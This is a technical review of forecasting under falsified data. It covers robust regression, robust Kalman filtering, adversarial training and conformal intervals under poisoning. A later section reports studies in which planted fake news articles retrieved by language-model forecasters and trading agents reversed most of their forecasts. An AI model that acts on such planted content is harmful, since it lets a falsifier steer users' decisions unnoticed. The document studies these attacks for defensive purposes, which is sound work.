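Pretrained models tend to revert to the average even when the data is sound. Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations without Fundamentals*, tested the pretrained models Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto on simple artificial series such as straight lines, waves and exponential growth. On a measure of how often forecasts lean towards the historical average, where 0.5 is ideal, the models scored between 0.66 and 0.80 on trends and waves. Their forecasts also varied only about half as much from step to step as the series themselves, and fell well short of exponential growth.

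Reverting to the average can look like rational caution. Suppose a factory's true load is 500 kilowatts, but a broken meter shows 900 for the last quarter of the history. The average of the history is then 600. A model that reverts fully to this average forecasts 600, which is much closer to the truth than 900, even though the model has not detected the fault. The forecast is still 100 kilowatts too high because the false readings raised the average. If the factory's load really has risen to 900, the same forecast is 300 kilowatts too low.

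The models also made little use of additional series. Ghoroghchian and colleagues gave Chronos-2 a second series that was an exact copy of the target, shifted to reveal its future values. On random walks, where nothing else could help, the model's error fell only from 1.02 to 0.98 times the error of a forecast that repeats the last value. In a test with Nvidia's share price, supplying the future price itself cut the error of a simple linear model with 840 parameters by 62.0%, but cut Chronos-2's error by only 6.3%.

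An upstream gauge gives about 14 hours' notice of changes in river level downstream. Adding its readings improved forecasts by 24.2% for the linear model and 5.9% for Chronos-2. Without those readings, Chronos-2 was the more accurate model, but adding them made the two almost equally accurate.

If a company adds a distributor's inflated estimates to Chronos-2 as a second series and the forecast hardly changes, that doesn't show that the model gave them less weight because they were inflated. It might have responded just as little to accurate estimates. Ghoroghchian and colleagues found that further training on series with useful leading indicators reduced Chronos-2's errors by 17% to 24%, so the model can be trained to make more use of such indicators.

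These results seem to conflict with those of Zhao and colleagues, whose pretrained models apparently followed false regimes. The test data may explain the difference. Ghoroghchian and colleagues used clean series, where the historical average is correct. Zhao and colleagues rewrote part of the history, sometimes enormously, so even a forecast that leaned towards the average could end up far from the truth. The tests on clean series can't be used to predict how far a model will follow a false one.

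There is much less evidence on whether prediction intervals widen. Zhao and colleagues scored squared errors, which do not depend on the interval. Zhou and colleagues used the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome. This score gets worse when the distribution is in the wrong place, too wide or too narrow, so readers cannot tell from a poor score which of these happened. In the GenCast experiments, Imgrund and colleagues measured the shift in the median of five forecasts, not the spread among them.

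Inflated readings can widen a forecast interval while moving it away from the true value. Suppose Chronos-2 gives an 80% interval of 460 to 540 kilowatts for a factory whose load will be 500. If someone inflates every reading in the history by 10%, rescaling should turn this into an interval of 506 to 594. The new interval is 10% wider, which might look like added caution, but it no longer contains the true load.

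## Fitting methods that resist false data, and what they cost

In an ordinary fit, a single false number can move the result without limit. Robust methods cap that influence. Most of them lose some accuracy when the data contains no false numbers, and their guarantees hold only up to a certain amount of false data.

### How many false values it takes

Suppose a factory's load over five hours was 460, 480, 500, 520 and 540 kilowatts. The mean and the median are both 500. If someone changes the 540 to 1,040, the mean rises to 600 and the median stays at 500. Changing the 460 instead would raise the median to 520, however large the false reading was. Two false readings can raise the median as far as 540, the largest true reading, and three can move it to any value.

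The breakdown point is the share of the data that someone must falsify to move an estimate arbitrarily far. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) gives a breakdown point of 0 for the mean, because one false value is enough in a sample of any size, and 50% for the median.

An estimate with a high breakdown point can still be inaccurate. With two false readings out of five, the median can be 40 kilowatts too high. The median is also less precise than the mean when no readings have been manipulated and their errors are normally distributed, with a variance about 57% higher in large samples.

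### Losses that limit large errors

Huber's loss is a compromise between the two. It squares small residuals (the gaps between the records and the fitted line), as least squares does, but grows only in proportion to large ones. With e as the residual in standard deviations and k as the threshold:

loss = e²/2 if |e| ≤ k, and k|e| − k²/2 otherwise

Jiao, Tang and colleagues describe the usual way to fit a Huber regression in *Ensuring Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting with A Robust Statistical Method*. The program first fits by least squares, then estimates the standard deviation of the errors from the median absolute residual, which a few false records barely affect. Records within k standard deviations of the line keep a weight of 1, and the others get k/|e|, where e is the residual in standard deviations. The program refits with these weights and repeats until the coefficients settle.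 With the usual k of 1.345 and normal errors, the method is 95% efficient, meaning it is as precise as least squares with 95% of the data.

Tukey's loss goes further by reducing a record's weight smoothly to zero as its residual reaches 4.685 standard deviations, so records beyond that limit have no effect on the fit. This limit also gives 95% efficiency. The table shows a record's influence on the fitted line, calculated as its weight times its residual.

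| Residual (standard deviations) | Least squares | Huber | Tukey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.35 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.35 | 0 |

Under Huber's loss, an extreme record affects the fit no more than a mildly unusual one, but it always has some effect. Tukey's loss behaves more like a heavy-tailed error model, in which very extreme records have less influence than moderately unusual ones.

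Neither loss gives a regression the median's 50% breakdown point, because of leverage. In the earlier eleven-day example, demand was 100 megawatts at 20 degrees and rose by 4 per degree, and one invented day at 40 degrees with demand of 76 flattened the least-squares line. Minimising absolute errors, which is how Huber's loss treats large residuals, keeps the slope at 4. But a second identical day, which makes two of the thirteen records false, drops the slope to about −0.95, because a line through both false days misses the eleven real days by a total of only 154 megawatts, while the original line misses the false days by 208. Tukey's loss can ignore both false days, but only if the program starts from a line close to the original one.

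Huber's usual threshold also depends on most residuals looking normal, which may not be true after a large attack. Jiao and colleagues replaced it with a rule that always reduces the weight of a fixed percentage of records, those with the largest residuals, though someone still has to choose the percentage. In simulated attacks on real load data, their rule gave much lower errors than the classic method when the false hours were numerous or greatly inflated.

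### Trimming the records that fit worst

Instead of reducing the weight of suspect records, a program can leave them out. Jagielski and colleagues proposed a method called TRIM to defend against their own poisoning attacks. It needs to know how many records are honest, and works as follows:

1. Fit the model to a random subset containing that many records.
2. Calculate the residual of every record, including those left out.
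3. Keep the same number of records with the smallest residuals, and refit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error on the kept records stops falling.

Suppose someone adds one invented day, at 25 degrees with demand of 80 megawatts, to the eleven real days. If TRIM's random subset includes the invented day but leaves out the 15-degree day, the first fit has a slope of about 2.4. The invented day is then 30 megawatts from the line, and no real day is more than about 10 megawatts away. TRIM therefore drops the invented day, and the next fit gives the correct slope of 4.

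In Jagielski and colleagues' tests, with up to 20% of the training data poisoned, TRIM's mean squared error was at most 1% higher than the clean model's. But on the house-price data, where the attack had multiplied one model's error by 60, fitting with Huber's loss more than tripled that already inflated error. Huber's method was built for stray outliers, and the false records resembled genuine ones too closely for it to pick them out.

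TRIM also comes with a guarantee if honest records outnumber false ones. With one false record for every five honest ones, the best possible trimmed least-squares fit has a mean squared error at most 1.25 times that of the clean model, measured on at least 80% of the honest records. However, TRIM doesn't always find this fit.

TRIM can fail when the false records are consistent with each other. Suppose someone adds five false days to eleven real ones, all at 25 degrees with demand of 80. Least squares on all sixteen days gives a slope of 0.49. If TRIM starts from that line and is set to keep eleven days, the correct number, it first drops the three hottest real days and two of the false ones. The new line passes closer to the false days, so the next round restores those two and drops two more real days. TRIM then stops, with all five false days in the fit and five real days left out. Its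 slope is −0.79, further from the true value of 4 than the 0.49 from ordinary least squares.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found the same problem in larger tests in 2026. In a simulated example, they gave TRIM the exact number of false points, but it still kept some of them once they made up about 24% of the data. They then tested TRIM, Huber's loss and SEVER, which looks for records with an unusual effect on the fit, on data about loans, heart disease, house prices and household energy use. Against the least conspicuous false points, most of the defences produced larger errors than using no defence. Even against attacks designed only to do damage, some defences reduced errors when fewer than about 15% of the records were false but increased them above that level.

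These results are compatible with those of Jagielski and colleagues, whose attacks pushed the false values to the edges of the permitted range, where trimming could detect them. A defence that works against the most damaging records may not work against slightly false ones.

Another weakness of TRIM is that it needs to know how many records are honest. Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues (2020), in *Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks*, consider this impractical. They instead weight each record by how its surroundings in the data compare with those of its neighbours, which cut the mean squared error by up to 76% compared with an undefended model. If all of a company's records are honest but it guesses that only four fifths are, TRIM leaves out a fifth of them. When the errors are normally distributed, the typical error of the remaining records is then about a third smaller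 than the real one, so prediction intervals based on those records would be too narrow.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' method, BayesClean, doesn't need an estimate of how many records are false. It fits a Bayesian regression, which gives a variance for every forecast, and rejects records that fall too far outside the expected range. False records that conflict with the genuine ones increase the variance and widen the range, so the method doesn't reject a fixed number of records. BayesClean was competitive with the other defences when few records were false, and better than most of them when more than 20% to 30% were. An older method that checks the training data against a small trusted set also did well, except on the house prices.

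### Guarantees from splitting the data

A company can also get a guarantee that holds whatever the false records look like. Hammoudeh and Lowd split the training data into separate blocks, fit a model to each, and use the median of the models' forecasts, so a false record can spoil only the model trained on its block.

Suppose eleven such models forecast a factory's load, and ten of them forecast less than 540 kilowatts. The median stays below 540 as long as at least six models do. An attacker would have to spoil five of the ten, so four false records cannot raise the forecast above 540. The company can calculate this limit for each forecast without knowing whether anyone has attacked.

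One version of the method certified half of the test forecasts for house prices in Ames, Iowa, and for life expectancy against changes to 1% of the training data. A certified forecast had to stay within 15% of the true price or within three years of the true life expectancy. Part of the guarantee covers only deleted records, so it is weaker against invented ones. Another version, which takes the median of the most similar past records instead of fitting models, certified 30% of the Ames forecasts against changes to 4% of the data.

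Each model learns from less data, which makes it less accurate. In the tests, using the most blocks reduced the highest share of forecasts the method could certify by up to 28%. Training many models also takes a lot of computation, as *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) notes. It distinguishes attackers who can make only limited changes to the data from those who can insert anything. Hammoudeh and Lowd's main guarantee covers the second kind, but only up to a stated number of records.

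### Filters that discount surprising readings

A deployed forecasting model receives readings one at a time and must update before it has thousands to compare. Engineers often use a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of a quantity and the variance of that estimate. It predicts the next reading, then moves the estimate by a fraction of the gap between the prediction and the actual reading. That fraction is the Bayesian weight on the reading, with the prediction as the prior.

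The ordinary filter assumes normal errors, so it never rejects an outlier. *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering* (2025) shows that a few bad readings can throw its estimates off abruptly, and that the effect can last. Duran-Martin, Altamirano and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes*, correct this by treating a reading as less precise the more it surprises the filter:

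surprise = reading − predicted reading

w² = 1 / (1 + surprise² / c²)

weight = prediction variance / (prediction variance + error variance / w²)

The constant c sets how far a reading must be from the prediction before the filter discounts it heavily. Suppose the filter predicts a load of 500 kilowatts, the prediction and the meter both have a standard deviation of 10, and c is 20.

| Reading | Ordinary estimate | Robust estimate | Robust standard deviation |
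|---|---|---|---|
| 510 | 505 | 504.4 | 7.5 |
| 600 | 550 | 503.7 | 9.8 |
| 5,000 | 2,750 | 500.1 | 10.0 |

No single reading can move the robust estimate by more than about 7 kilowatts here. The estimate performs only slightly worse on accurate data. After a reading of 510, it moves by 4.4 instead of 5, and its standard deviation is 7.5 instead of 7.1.

Duran-Martin and colleagues tested the filter on simulated moving objects, with 5% of the position readings centred on twice the true value. It tracked the objects correctly and ran as fast as the ordinary filter, while two earlier robust filters took 3.7 and 5.3 times as long. However, it assumes the meter's normal error variance is known. The standard deviation of its load estimate also never rises above the prediction's 10 kilowatts, however strange the reading. Under the honest-or-invented model, a suspicious report could leave the forecaster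 less certain than before. This filter can't represent that doubt, because it describes the load with a single-peaked distribution.

### When the jump is real

The same filter works badly if the factory has started a new production line and its load really is 600 from now on. Suppose every later reading is 600, and normal drift adds a variance of 50 to the prediction between readings. After four readings, the ordinary filter's estimate is 594, while the robust filter's is only 525. The robust filter takes ten readings to reach 593.

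Duran-Martin and colleagues also describe a version that gives zero weight to any reading that differs from the filter's estimate by more than a fixed threshold. If the threshold is below 100 kilowatts, that filter rejects every reading of 600, and its estimate stays at 500 permanently.

*Optimally Robust Kalman Filtering at Work* (2010) distinguishes additive outliers, which affect only the reading, from innovation outliers, which change the quantity itself and carry over into later values. A filter should respond to the two differently. *Innovative And Additive Outlier Robust Kalman Filtering With A Robust Particle Filter* (2020) points out that filters built for additive outliers respond even less than the ordinary filter to real jumps in the quantity. In the simulations reported in *Robust Kalman tracking and smoothing with propagating and non-propagating outliers* (2012), a filter built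 for innovation outliers followed real jumps almost at once, while the ordinary filter lagged.

It often takes a few more readings to tell whether a surprising one is a brief spike or a real jump, because only a real jump lasts. A filter can keep both explanations open until then. The 2020 work does this by tracking many possible histories at once, which takes more computing than keeping a single running estimate. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) includes a separate method for series that change both abruptly and gradually.

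Waiting doesn't help against lasting inflation. A meter that starts to read 20% too high also shows 600 every hour, and no filter that uses only that meter's readings can distinguish this from a new production line. The robust filter only delays the error by a few hours. The company would need a second source of data, such as an independent meter.

### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training prepares a model for small, carefully chosen changes to its inputs that no outlier test would catch. Developers train the model normally, calculate which changes would do the most damage, and continue training on the altered inputs with the true outcomes as targets. Anand and Pappas limit the size of each attack so that it doesn't trigger the alarm that monitors the readings.

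The table shows their average absolute errors on three data sets, before and after adversarial training. Each data set has its own units.

| Data | Honest inputs, before | Honest inputs, after | Under attack, before | Under attack, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River flow | 10.62 | 7.35 | 12.06 | 10.10 |
| US births | 379.1 | 366.1 | 380.3 | 367.2 |
| San Francisco traffic | 0.01206 | 0.01274 | 0.0692 | 0.0655 |

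With honest inputs, the training made forecasts about 6% worse for traffic but better for the other two datasets. The error on the electricity data fell from 48.2 to 46.4. Anand and Pappas attribute such gains to less overfitting.

The table gives little evidence that the training made the models more robust. On the river data, an attack added 1.4 to the error before the training and 2.8 after it. The forecasts under attack improved only because all the forecasts did. The defended models had received extra training, so a fair comparison would give the undefended models the same amount. On the electricity data, the best defence still left an error of 108 under attack, more than twice the error with unmanipulated inputs. That result used a different alarm from the one in the table.

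### Why this defence makes a model more cautious

For linear regression, it is possible to work out exactly what adversarial training does. An attacker who can change each input by up to ε moves the forecast in whichever direction adds to the existing error, so by the earlier formula for the largest shift:

worst error = |honest error| + ε × (|b₁| + |b₂| + ...)

Fitting a model to minimise this worst error therefore penalises large coefficients. *Robust Regression and Lasso* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2010) proved that least-squares fitting against a worst-case change of this kind is equivalent to the lasso, which penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Zachariah and colleagues, 2023) found that adversarial training can match the lasso or ridge regression, which penalises squared coefficients,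 when the model has fewer coefficients than records and the inputs are symmetric around zero.

Compare the earlier two-reading model of the factory's load (A) with a simpler one (B):

A: forecast = 100 + 1.2 × latest reading − 0.4 × previous reading

B: forecast = 100 + 0.8 × latest reading

Suppose model A has an average error of 20 kilowatts on unmanipulated data and model B has an average error of 22. If an attacker can change each reading by 5 kilowatts, the worst case adds 8 to A's error and 4 to B's, for totals of 28 and 26. Adversarial training would select B because its worst-case error is lower, even though its error on unmanipulated data is 2 kilowatts higher.

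B also responds less to real changes, because the penalty applies to every reading, true or false. If the load really rises by 10 kilowatts in the latest hour, A's forecast rises by 12 and B's by only 8. This makes sense only if ε reflects the changes that attackers actually make. If ε is too large, the model underreacts to accurate data every day to guard against an attack that may never happen.

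### Prediction intervals from past errors

The methods so far protect the forecast itself. Split conformal prediction turns any model's forecasts into intervals, using the errors the model made on records it was not trained on:

1. Fit the model to one part of the data.
2. Calculate its absolute errors on a separate part, the calibration set.
3. Sort these errors. For an 80% interval from n errors, take the one whose rank is 0.8 × (n + 1), rounded up.
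4. Add this error to each new forecast and subtract it, to get the ends of the interval.

Suppose the errors in nine calibration hours are 4, 7, 9, 12, 15, 18, 22, 30 and 41 kilowatts. The rank is 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the eighth smallest error is 30. If the model forecasts 500, the interval is 470 to 530.

If the next hour is like the calibration hours, its error is equally likely to have any of the ten possible ranks among theirs, so it has at least an 80% chance of being no larger than the eighth smallest. This holds for any model and doesn't require normally distributed errors. However, a series that changes over time often doesn't meet the condition that the new hour is like the calibration hours.

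Random errors in the calibration targets usually make the intervals too wide. If the model's true errors are normal with a standard deviation of 20 kilowatts, and the load meter adds random errors with a standard deviation of 15, the apparent errors have a standard deviation of 25. With many calibration hours, the interval is then the forecast plus or minus 32 kilowatts instead of 26, and it contains the true load about 89% of the time instead of 80%. Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues showed in *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* that when noise spreads out the targets in this way, the intervals generally still contain the true value at least as often as intended.

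Inflation can instead make a prediction interval contain the true value less often than it should. Suppose a distributor overstates every load by 10% in both the training and the calibration data. The model then forecasts 550 when the load will average 500, and the calibration errors don't reveal the bias. The 80% interval runs from about 522 to 578 and contains the true load only about 14% of the time.

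Someone can also falsify only part of the calibration set. Clarkson, Xu and colleagues found in *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* that the effect depends on whether the false records have larger or smaller errors than the honest ones. The table shows the two extremes for an 80% interval with a large calibration set.

| Share of calibration records that are false | True coverage if the false errors are all tiny | True coverage if they are all huge |
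|---|---|---|
| 5% | 78.9% | 84.2% |
| 10% | 77.8% | 88.9% |
| 20% | 75.0% | 100% |

Someone who wanted to make a model look more certain than it is would add invented hours in which the load almost exactly matched the forecast. If these make up 10% of the records, they lower the interval's coverage by only about two percentage points. Invented hours with huge errors do more damage, because at 20% of the records they make the interval wide enough to contain every real outcome and perhaps too wide to use.

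If a company knows that at most k of its calibration records are false, it can guarantee at least 80% coverage, whatever the false values are, by using the error k places higher in the sorted list. This works because k false records can't move a genuine error by more than k ranks. In the nine-hour example, allowing for one false record means using 41 instead of 30, which widens the interval to 459 to 541. Allowing for two would require a tenth error, which doesn't exist, so no finite interval has the guarantee.

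With a larger calibration set, this protection widens the interval less. With 1,000 hours and at most 50 false ones, the company would use the 851st error instead of the 801st. If the true errors are normally distributed and no record is false, the interval is about 12% wider than necessary and contains the load about 85% of the time.

None of this covers false readings at forecast time, because the new hour is no longer like the calibration hours. In the earlier 84-reading model, changes of 5 kilowatts per reading could move a forecast by 42 kilowatts. If the 80% interval computed from true readings is 474 to 526, such an attack moves it to 516 to 568, which contains the true load only about a fifth of the time. To keep the guarantee, the company would have to add 42 kilowatts to each side of every interval, whether or not anyone is attacking. A model with coefficients half as large would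 need only 21 kilowatts on each side.

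## What fabricated news does to language-model forecasters

A robust fitting method can discount a false number by comparing it with many genuine ones, but a retrieval-based forecaster may have only one article about an event. If somebody invented the event, the damage depends on whether the search finds the article and how much the model then changes its forecast.

### Where a false article enters

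Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, tested a common design that answers a yes-or-no question in five steps:

1. The model writes several search queries.
2. The search returns the 20 closest matches among articles available before the forecast date.
3. The model rates each article's relevance from 1 to 6 and keeps the best.
4. It condenses each one into bullet points.
5. It forecasts five times from those points, and the system reports the median.

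A false article enters with the genuine ones at step 2. Step 3 doesn't remove it, because the rating measures relevance to the question, not truth. Lu and Zhang's false articles had an average relevance of 5.8, compared with 3.4 for genuine ones. Taking the median in step 5 reduces the model's random variation, but it doesn't help much against a false article, because all five forecasts use the same bullet points and so share any error that comes from them.

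Larger systems search many times. In Alur and colleagues' AIA Forecaster, ten agents search separately before a supervising model reviews their forecasts. A system that xAI built on its Grok model averages eight forecasts and can run up to six searches for each. Extra searches give a system more chances to find both useful news and the false article.

### How far models follow an article they have read

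Zhang and Stadie measured both stages in November 2026, using 183 questions about share returns and 308 prediction-market questions about sports, politics and economic releases. For each question, they chose a direction in advance and prepared one article about an invented event that supported it. They tested Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.20, GPT-5.6, GLM-5.3 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

In the first test, the model read five passages, and the false article always came first. The main measure was the reversal rate, the share of forecasts that initially disagreed with the false article but switched to agreeing with it. The table compares this rate with the rate when the model had not read the article. It also shows how often a false or a genuine article changed the decision a user would make based on the forecast.

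| | Stock questions | Prediction-market questions |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal rate with the false article | 82% | 74% |
| Reversal rate without it | 17% | 5% |
| Decisions changed by the false article | 64% | 52% |
| Decisions changed by a genuine article in the same place | 22% | 17% |

Every model followed the article most of the time. On stocks, the reversal rate ranged from 75% for Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3 Flash to 97% for Grok 4.20. On market questions, the rate was 88% for politics, 83% for economic releases and 51% for sports.

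The results with genuine articles show that adding a new document is not enough to cause most of this effect. They don't show that models give more weight to false reports than to true ones, because the genuine articles were not selected for their relevance to the question. Testing that would require true reports of events as important as the fabricated ones.

A reversal isn't always an overreaction, either. In one run, the Grok system forecast that Disney's shares would rise 1.4% over five days. After it found a false report that a regulator had fined the company $2.5 billion, it forecast a fall of 2.4%. Suppose each forecast would be right if its version of events were true, and let p be the probability that the report is genuine:

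warranted forecast = p × (−2.4%) + (1 − p) × 1.4%

If 80% of such reports are genuine, the warranted forecast is a fall of about 1.6%, which is still a reversal. The forecast should stay positive only if fewer than about 37% are genuine. The experiment can't be used to estimate this share, because every planted article was false, just as every apparent regime change was false in Zhao and colleagues' tests of numerical models.

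Still, a report of a fine that large is less likely to be true if it appears in only one place, because many outlets would report a real one. The models rarely accounted for this. Zhang and Stadie used another language model to review the written explanations for the forecasts. When the system searched only once, the explanations gave the invented event as a reason for the forecast in 95% of cases and included doubts about whether it was real in only 6%.

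### Why wider searching gives little protection

In the second test, Zhang and Stadie added the false article to an archive of genuine news and let each system search for itself. A forecaster that searches only once often missed it. Four of the five single-search designs found the article in 2% to 4% of runs on the stock questions, and the fifth, which combined keyword matching with a search by meaning, found it in 15%. For that design, 76% of opposing forecasts reversed when the search found the article and 20% when it didn't. Together these rates imply:

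overall reversal rate ≈ 0.15 × 76% + 0.85 × 20% ≈ 28%

Most of that 28% is ordinary variation between runs, not the effect of the article. The systems that search many times found the article far more often. The table compares them with the better single-search design, using 60 of the stock questions and all the market questions. Each cell shows how often the search found the article, followed by the overall reversal rate.

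| Questions | Single search | AIA Forecaster | Grok system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 17%, 33% | 88%, 33% | 90%, 41% |
| Sports | 23%, 16% | 88%, 22% | 85%, 26% |
| Politics | 33%, 31% | 98%, 63% | 97%, 74% |
| Economic releases | 28%, 30% | 89%, 46% | 83%, 57% |

On political questions, the systems that search most were about twice as likely to end up favoring the outcome the falsifier was promoting. On stocks, the AIA Forecaster did no worse than the single search, because it found the fabricated article more often but followed it less.

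Reading more genuine news explains most of that resistance. When Zhang and Stadie made sure every system read the article, the reversal rate on stocks with the Gemini, GPT and GLM models was 80% for a single search and 54% for the AIA Forecaster. Each of the AIA Forecaster's agents read about 22 passages instead of five. The article changed 60% of decisions for a single search, 39% for one agent and 34% for the whole system, so averaging the ten agents added little resistance. With Grok 4.20, the extra reading hardly helped, and the AIA Forecaster reversed 96% of opposing forecasts.

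In 29% of the runs in which the agents had to read the article, the AIA Forecaster's supervising model flagged the event as resting on a single report or missing from other coverage. But it reported enough confidence to replace the agents' average in only 10 of 300 runs. When the system did its own searches, the supervising model replaced the average in 15 of 180 runs, and in 11 of those it moved the forecast towards the false article. Requiring high confidence before any change works badly when a report is doubtful but can't be disproved, because the doubt is a good reason to give the report less weight but not to be confident in another forecast.

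The retrieval rates of about 90% may not hold on the open web. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt both systems from published descriptions and ran them on archives of about 3,000 to 4,500 passages, where a false article has little competition. But on questions about whether a price would pass a certain level, so many genuine price reports ranked above the false article that the single search retrieved it only 5% of the time.

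A larger archive doesn't necessarily protect a forecaster. Lu and Zhang used 17.4 million articles, and their search still found 84% of the false articles. Their system considered 20 articles per question instead of five passages, which may partly explain why their results differ from those of Zhang and Stadie's single searches. Genuine coverage protects a forecaster only if it addresses the question as directly as the false article does.

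### Contradictory reports did not make models hedge

A forecaster that reads two equally credible but contradictory reports should make a forecast between the two and state more uncertainty. Zhang and Stadie tested this on 41 stock questions by adding a second false article supporting the opposite direction. They counted a forecast as too small to act on if it fell below a threshold set in advance, such as 1.5 percentage points for most five-day returns.

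| False articles read | Forecasts too small to act on | Forecasts on the first article's side |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | – |
| One | 30% | 86% |
| Two, opposed | 31% | 44% |

The second article changed the direction of many forecasts but did not make them more cautious. With both articles present, the median forecast was 1.9 times as large as in the clean runs, which used the same questions without false articles.

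In one case, a model's clean forecast for Texas Instruments was a rise of 0.6% over five days. It then read about an invented supply contract and an invented lawsuit. It forecast a rise of 4.0% when the contract came first and a fall of 6.5% when the lawsuit came first. The order of the articles carries no information about the company, so this 10.5-point difference is corrupted updating regardless of how much weight the reports deserve. The two forecasts average to a fall of 1.25%, which would have been too small to act on. Order mattered less in most cases. Across the 41 questions, moving an article from second place to first raised its share of the forecasts by about nine points.

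The models had noticed the contradiction. Their explanations mentioned it in 83% of cases, but none of the 614 explanations hedged about the direction.

The AIA Forecaster came closer to hedging. With two false articles, 61% of its forecasts were too small to act on, up from 54% with one but still below the 76% in clean runs. Its agents' forecasts fell on different sides, so they partly cancelled out when averaged.

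Zhang and Stadie asked the models for a single number, a direction and a short explanation, so the models had no prediction interval to widen. Contradictory news did not shrink their point forecasts, but a system that reports intervals, or probabilities for yes-or-no questions, might respond differently.

### Why average accuracy hid the harm

False news did not lower accuracy on the 183 stock questions. The table shows how often the single-search systems forecast the right direction.

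| Direction supported by the false article | Clean runs | With the false article |
|---|---|---|
| Turned out wrong (87 questions) | 50% | 15% |
| Turned out right (96 questions) | 46% | 86% |
| All questions | 48% | 52% |

Zhang and Stadie chose which outcome each fabricated article would favor without knowing the real outcomes, so the articles were right about half the time. The forecasts followed the articles and were also right about half the time. Someone fabricating news could therefore choose which way a user bets, and the user's overall record would look normal.

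Average accuracy did not reveal the harm because the forecasts made without false articles were already no better than coin tosses. If a forecaster is normally right 80% of the time, following false articles that point to the correct outcome half the time cuts its accuracy to 50%, a drop that is easy to notice. Average accuracy is therefore least useful for detecting false news in fields where forecasting is hardest, such as short-term share prices.

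False news can improve a forecaster's score. Only 15% of Lu and Zhang's questions resolved Yes, but one of their forecasters gave an average probability of 49%. Its Brier score was 0.250 in clean runs. Five false articles supporting Yes worsened it to 0.451, while five supporting No improved it to 0.217, because they pushed a forecaster that overestimated Yes toward the answer that was usually correct. The harm can be detected only by comparing the forecast with a clean run on the same question.

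The effect was smaller for longer-range forecasts. Zhang and Stadie also used share-price questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark for forecasters. A false article reversed 72% of opposing forecasts for the next 7 days and 54% for the next 30. The smaller effect may be reasonable, since other events have more time to affect the price.

### More articles and smaller models

Lu and Zhang tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Hermes-3-8B, on 500 ForecastBench questions. They measured the share of forecasts that moved across 0.5 to the side the false articles supported. When the articles supported Yes, the share for the basic Qwen forecaster was 56% with one article, 70% with three, 74% with five and 89% with ten. Ten articles raised its average probability by 0.27.

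Some of those forecasts would have moved anyway. When the same forecaster ran twice with no new articles, 12% of its forecasts crossed 0.5. Five articles that gave equal weight to both sides moved 30% of the forecasts below 0.5 above it. One-sided content therefore accounts for about 44 of the 74 percentage points at five articles. Lu and Zhang ran the balanced control only with five articles, so the 56% can't be corrected in the same way.

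These models were also weak forecasters. Always answering 15% would have scored 0.127 on these questions, better than any of the models did with or without news. The basic Qwen forecaster's average probability was 33% without news and 49% with it, although few of the events happened. Almost any article on the subject seems to have raised its forecast, so a larger system with better judgement might be less affected by fabricated news.

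The number of false articles had less effect in Zhang and Stadie's experiments. On stock questions where the clean forecast was confident and opposed the false article, three false articles reversed 76% of forecasts, the same as one. Putting eight paraphrased copies in the archive instead of one only raised the chance of finding at least one from 21% to 28%. By contrast, Lu and Zhang's system kept up to ten articles, so extra false ones could make up more of what it read. When at least three quarters of the articles it kept were false, the average shift reached 0.39.

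Lu and Zhang also tried to make a forecaster more cautious. They told Qwen to rely on base rates and be sceptical of speculative or single-source reports, and let it keep only the five most relevant articles. This improved its clean Brier score from 0.250 to 0.184. But false articles supporting Yes moved its forecasts further, by 0.22 instead of 0.18 after subtracting the effect of balanced articles. The stricter filter removed more genuine articles than false ones, leaving an average of 3.7 false articles out of 5, compared with 4.1 out of 10 before. Because the instructions and the filter changed together, the experiment can't show whether the instructions alone helped.

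The publisher named on a false article made almost no difference to its effect. False articles raised the average probability by 0.215 when attributed to major news agencies, 0.212 when attributed to obscure websites and 0.214 when attributed to the outlets most common in the archive. Lu and Zhang conclude that the forecaster does not take a report's source into account. But the model condensed the articles into bullet points before forecasting, and the publisher's name may have been lost in that step. A language model that receives the name when forecasting may respond differently to different publishers.

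Both studies found that someone who can only publish articles, and can't see the model or its searches, can change a forecast. Their headline rates aren't directly comparable, because Zhang and Stadie's 74% and 82% come from models that had to read the article, while Lu and Zhang's 56% includes questions where the search missed it. Both also found that ways of screening or dividing the articles can stop a single false one but fail against some larger attacks.

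Neither study included true reports as important and one-sided as the false ones, so the results can't show whether the models discounted only false reports or were sceptical of all reports of that kind. The studies also didn't test what happens after a company or government denies a false story, as often happens. Both used private archives because a live test would have meant publishing false news.

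An earlier set of cases did use live web pages. Lu and Zhang cite FutureX, a benchmark of questions about future events, whose developers put up fake news pages in July 2025 and included the addresses in questions to four commercial research agents. In five cases, covering sports, an election and a ceasefire, three of the agents adopted the false prediction every time, even after consulting other sources. The fourth, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, never did. Lu and Zhang rightly call this evidence anecdotal. Because the developers directed the agents to the fake pages and revised pages that failed to mislead, the cases show that fake news can sway these agents but not how often it would.

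### When the forecast leads to a trade

A trading agent uses the news to decide whether to buy, sell or hold. Its forecast can change substantially without changing that decision, so trades are a less sensitive measure of the effect of false news than forecast probabilities are.

Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, altered headlines in ways that human readers would not notice. Altering one day's headlines cut a trading system's annual return by 3.67 percentage points on average and by 17.70 at most, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents. The survey also describes AutoRedTrader, in which 69% of fake news items reached the agent's decision but only 26.7% changed the trade.

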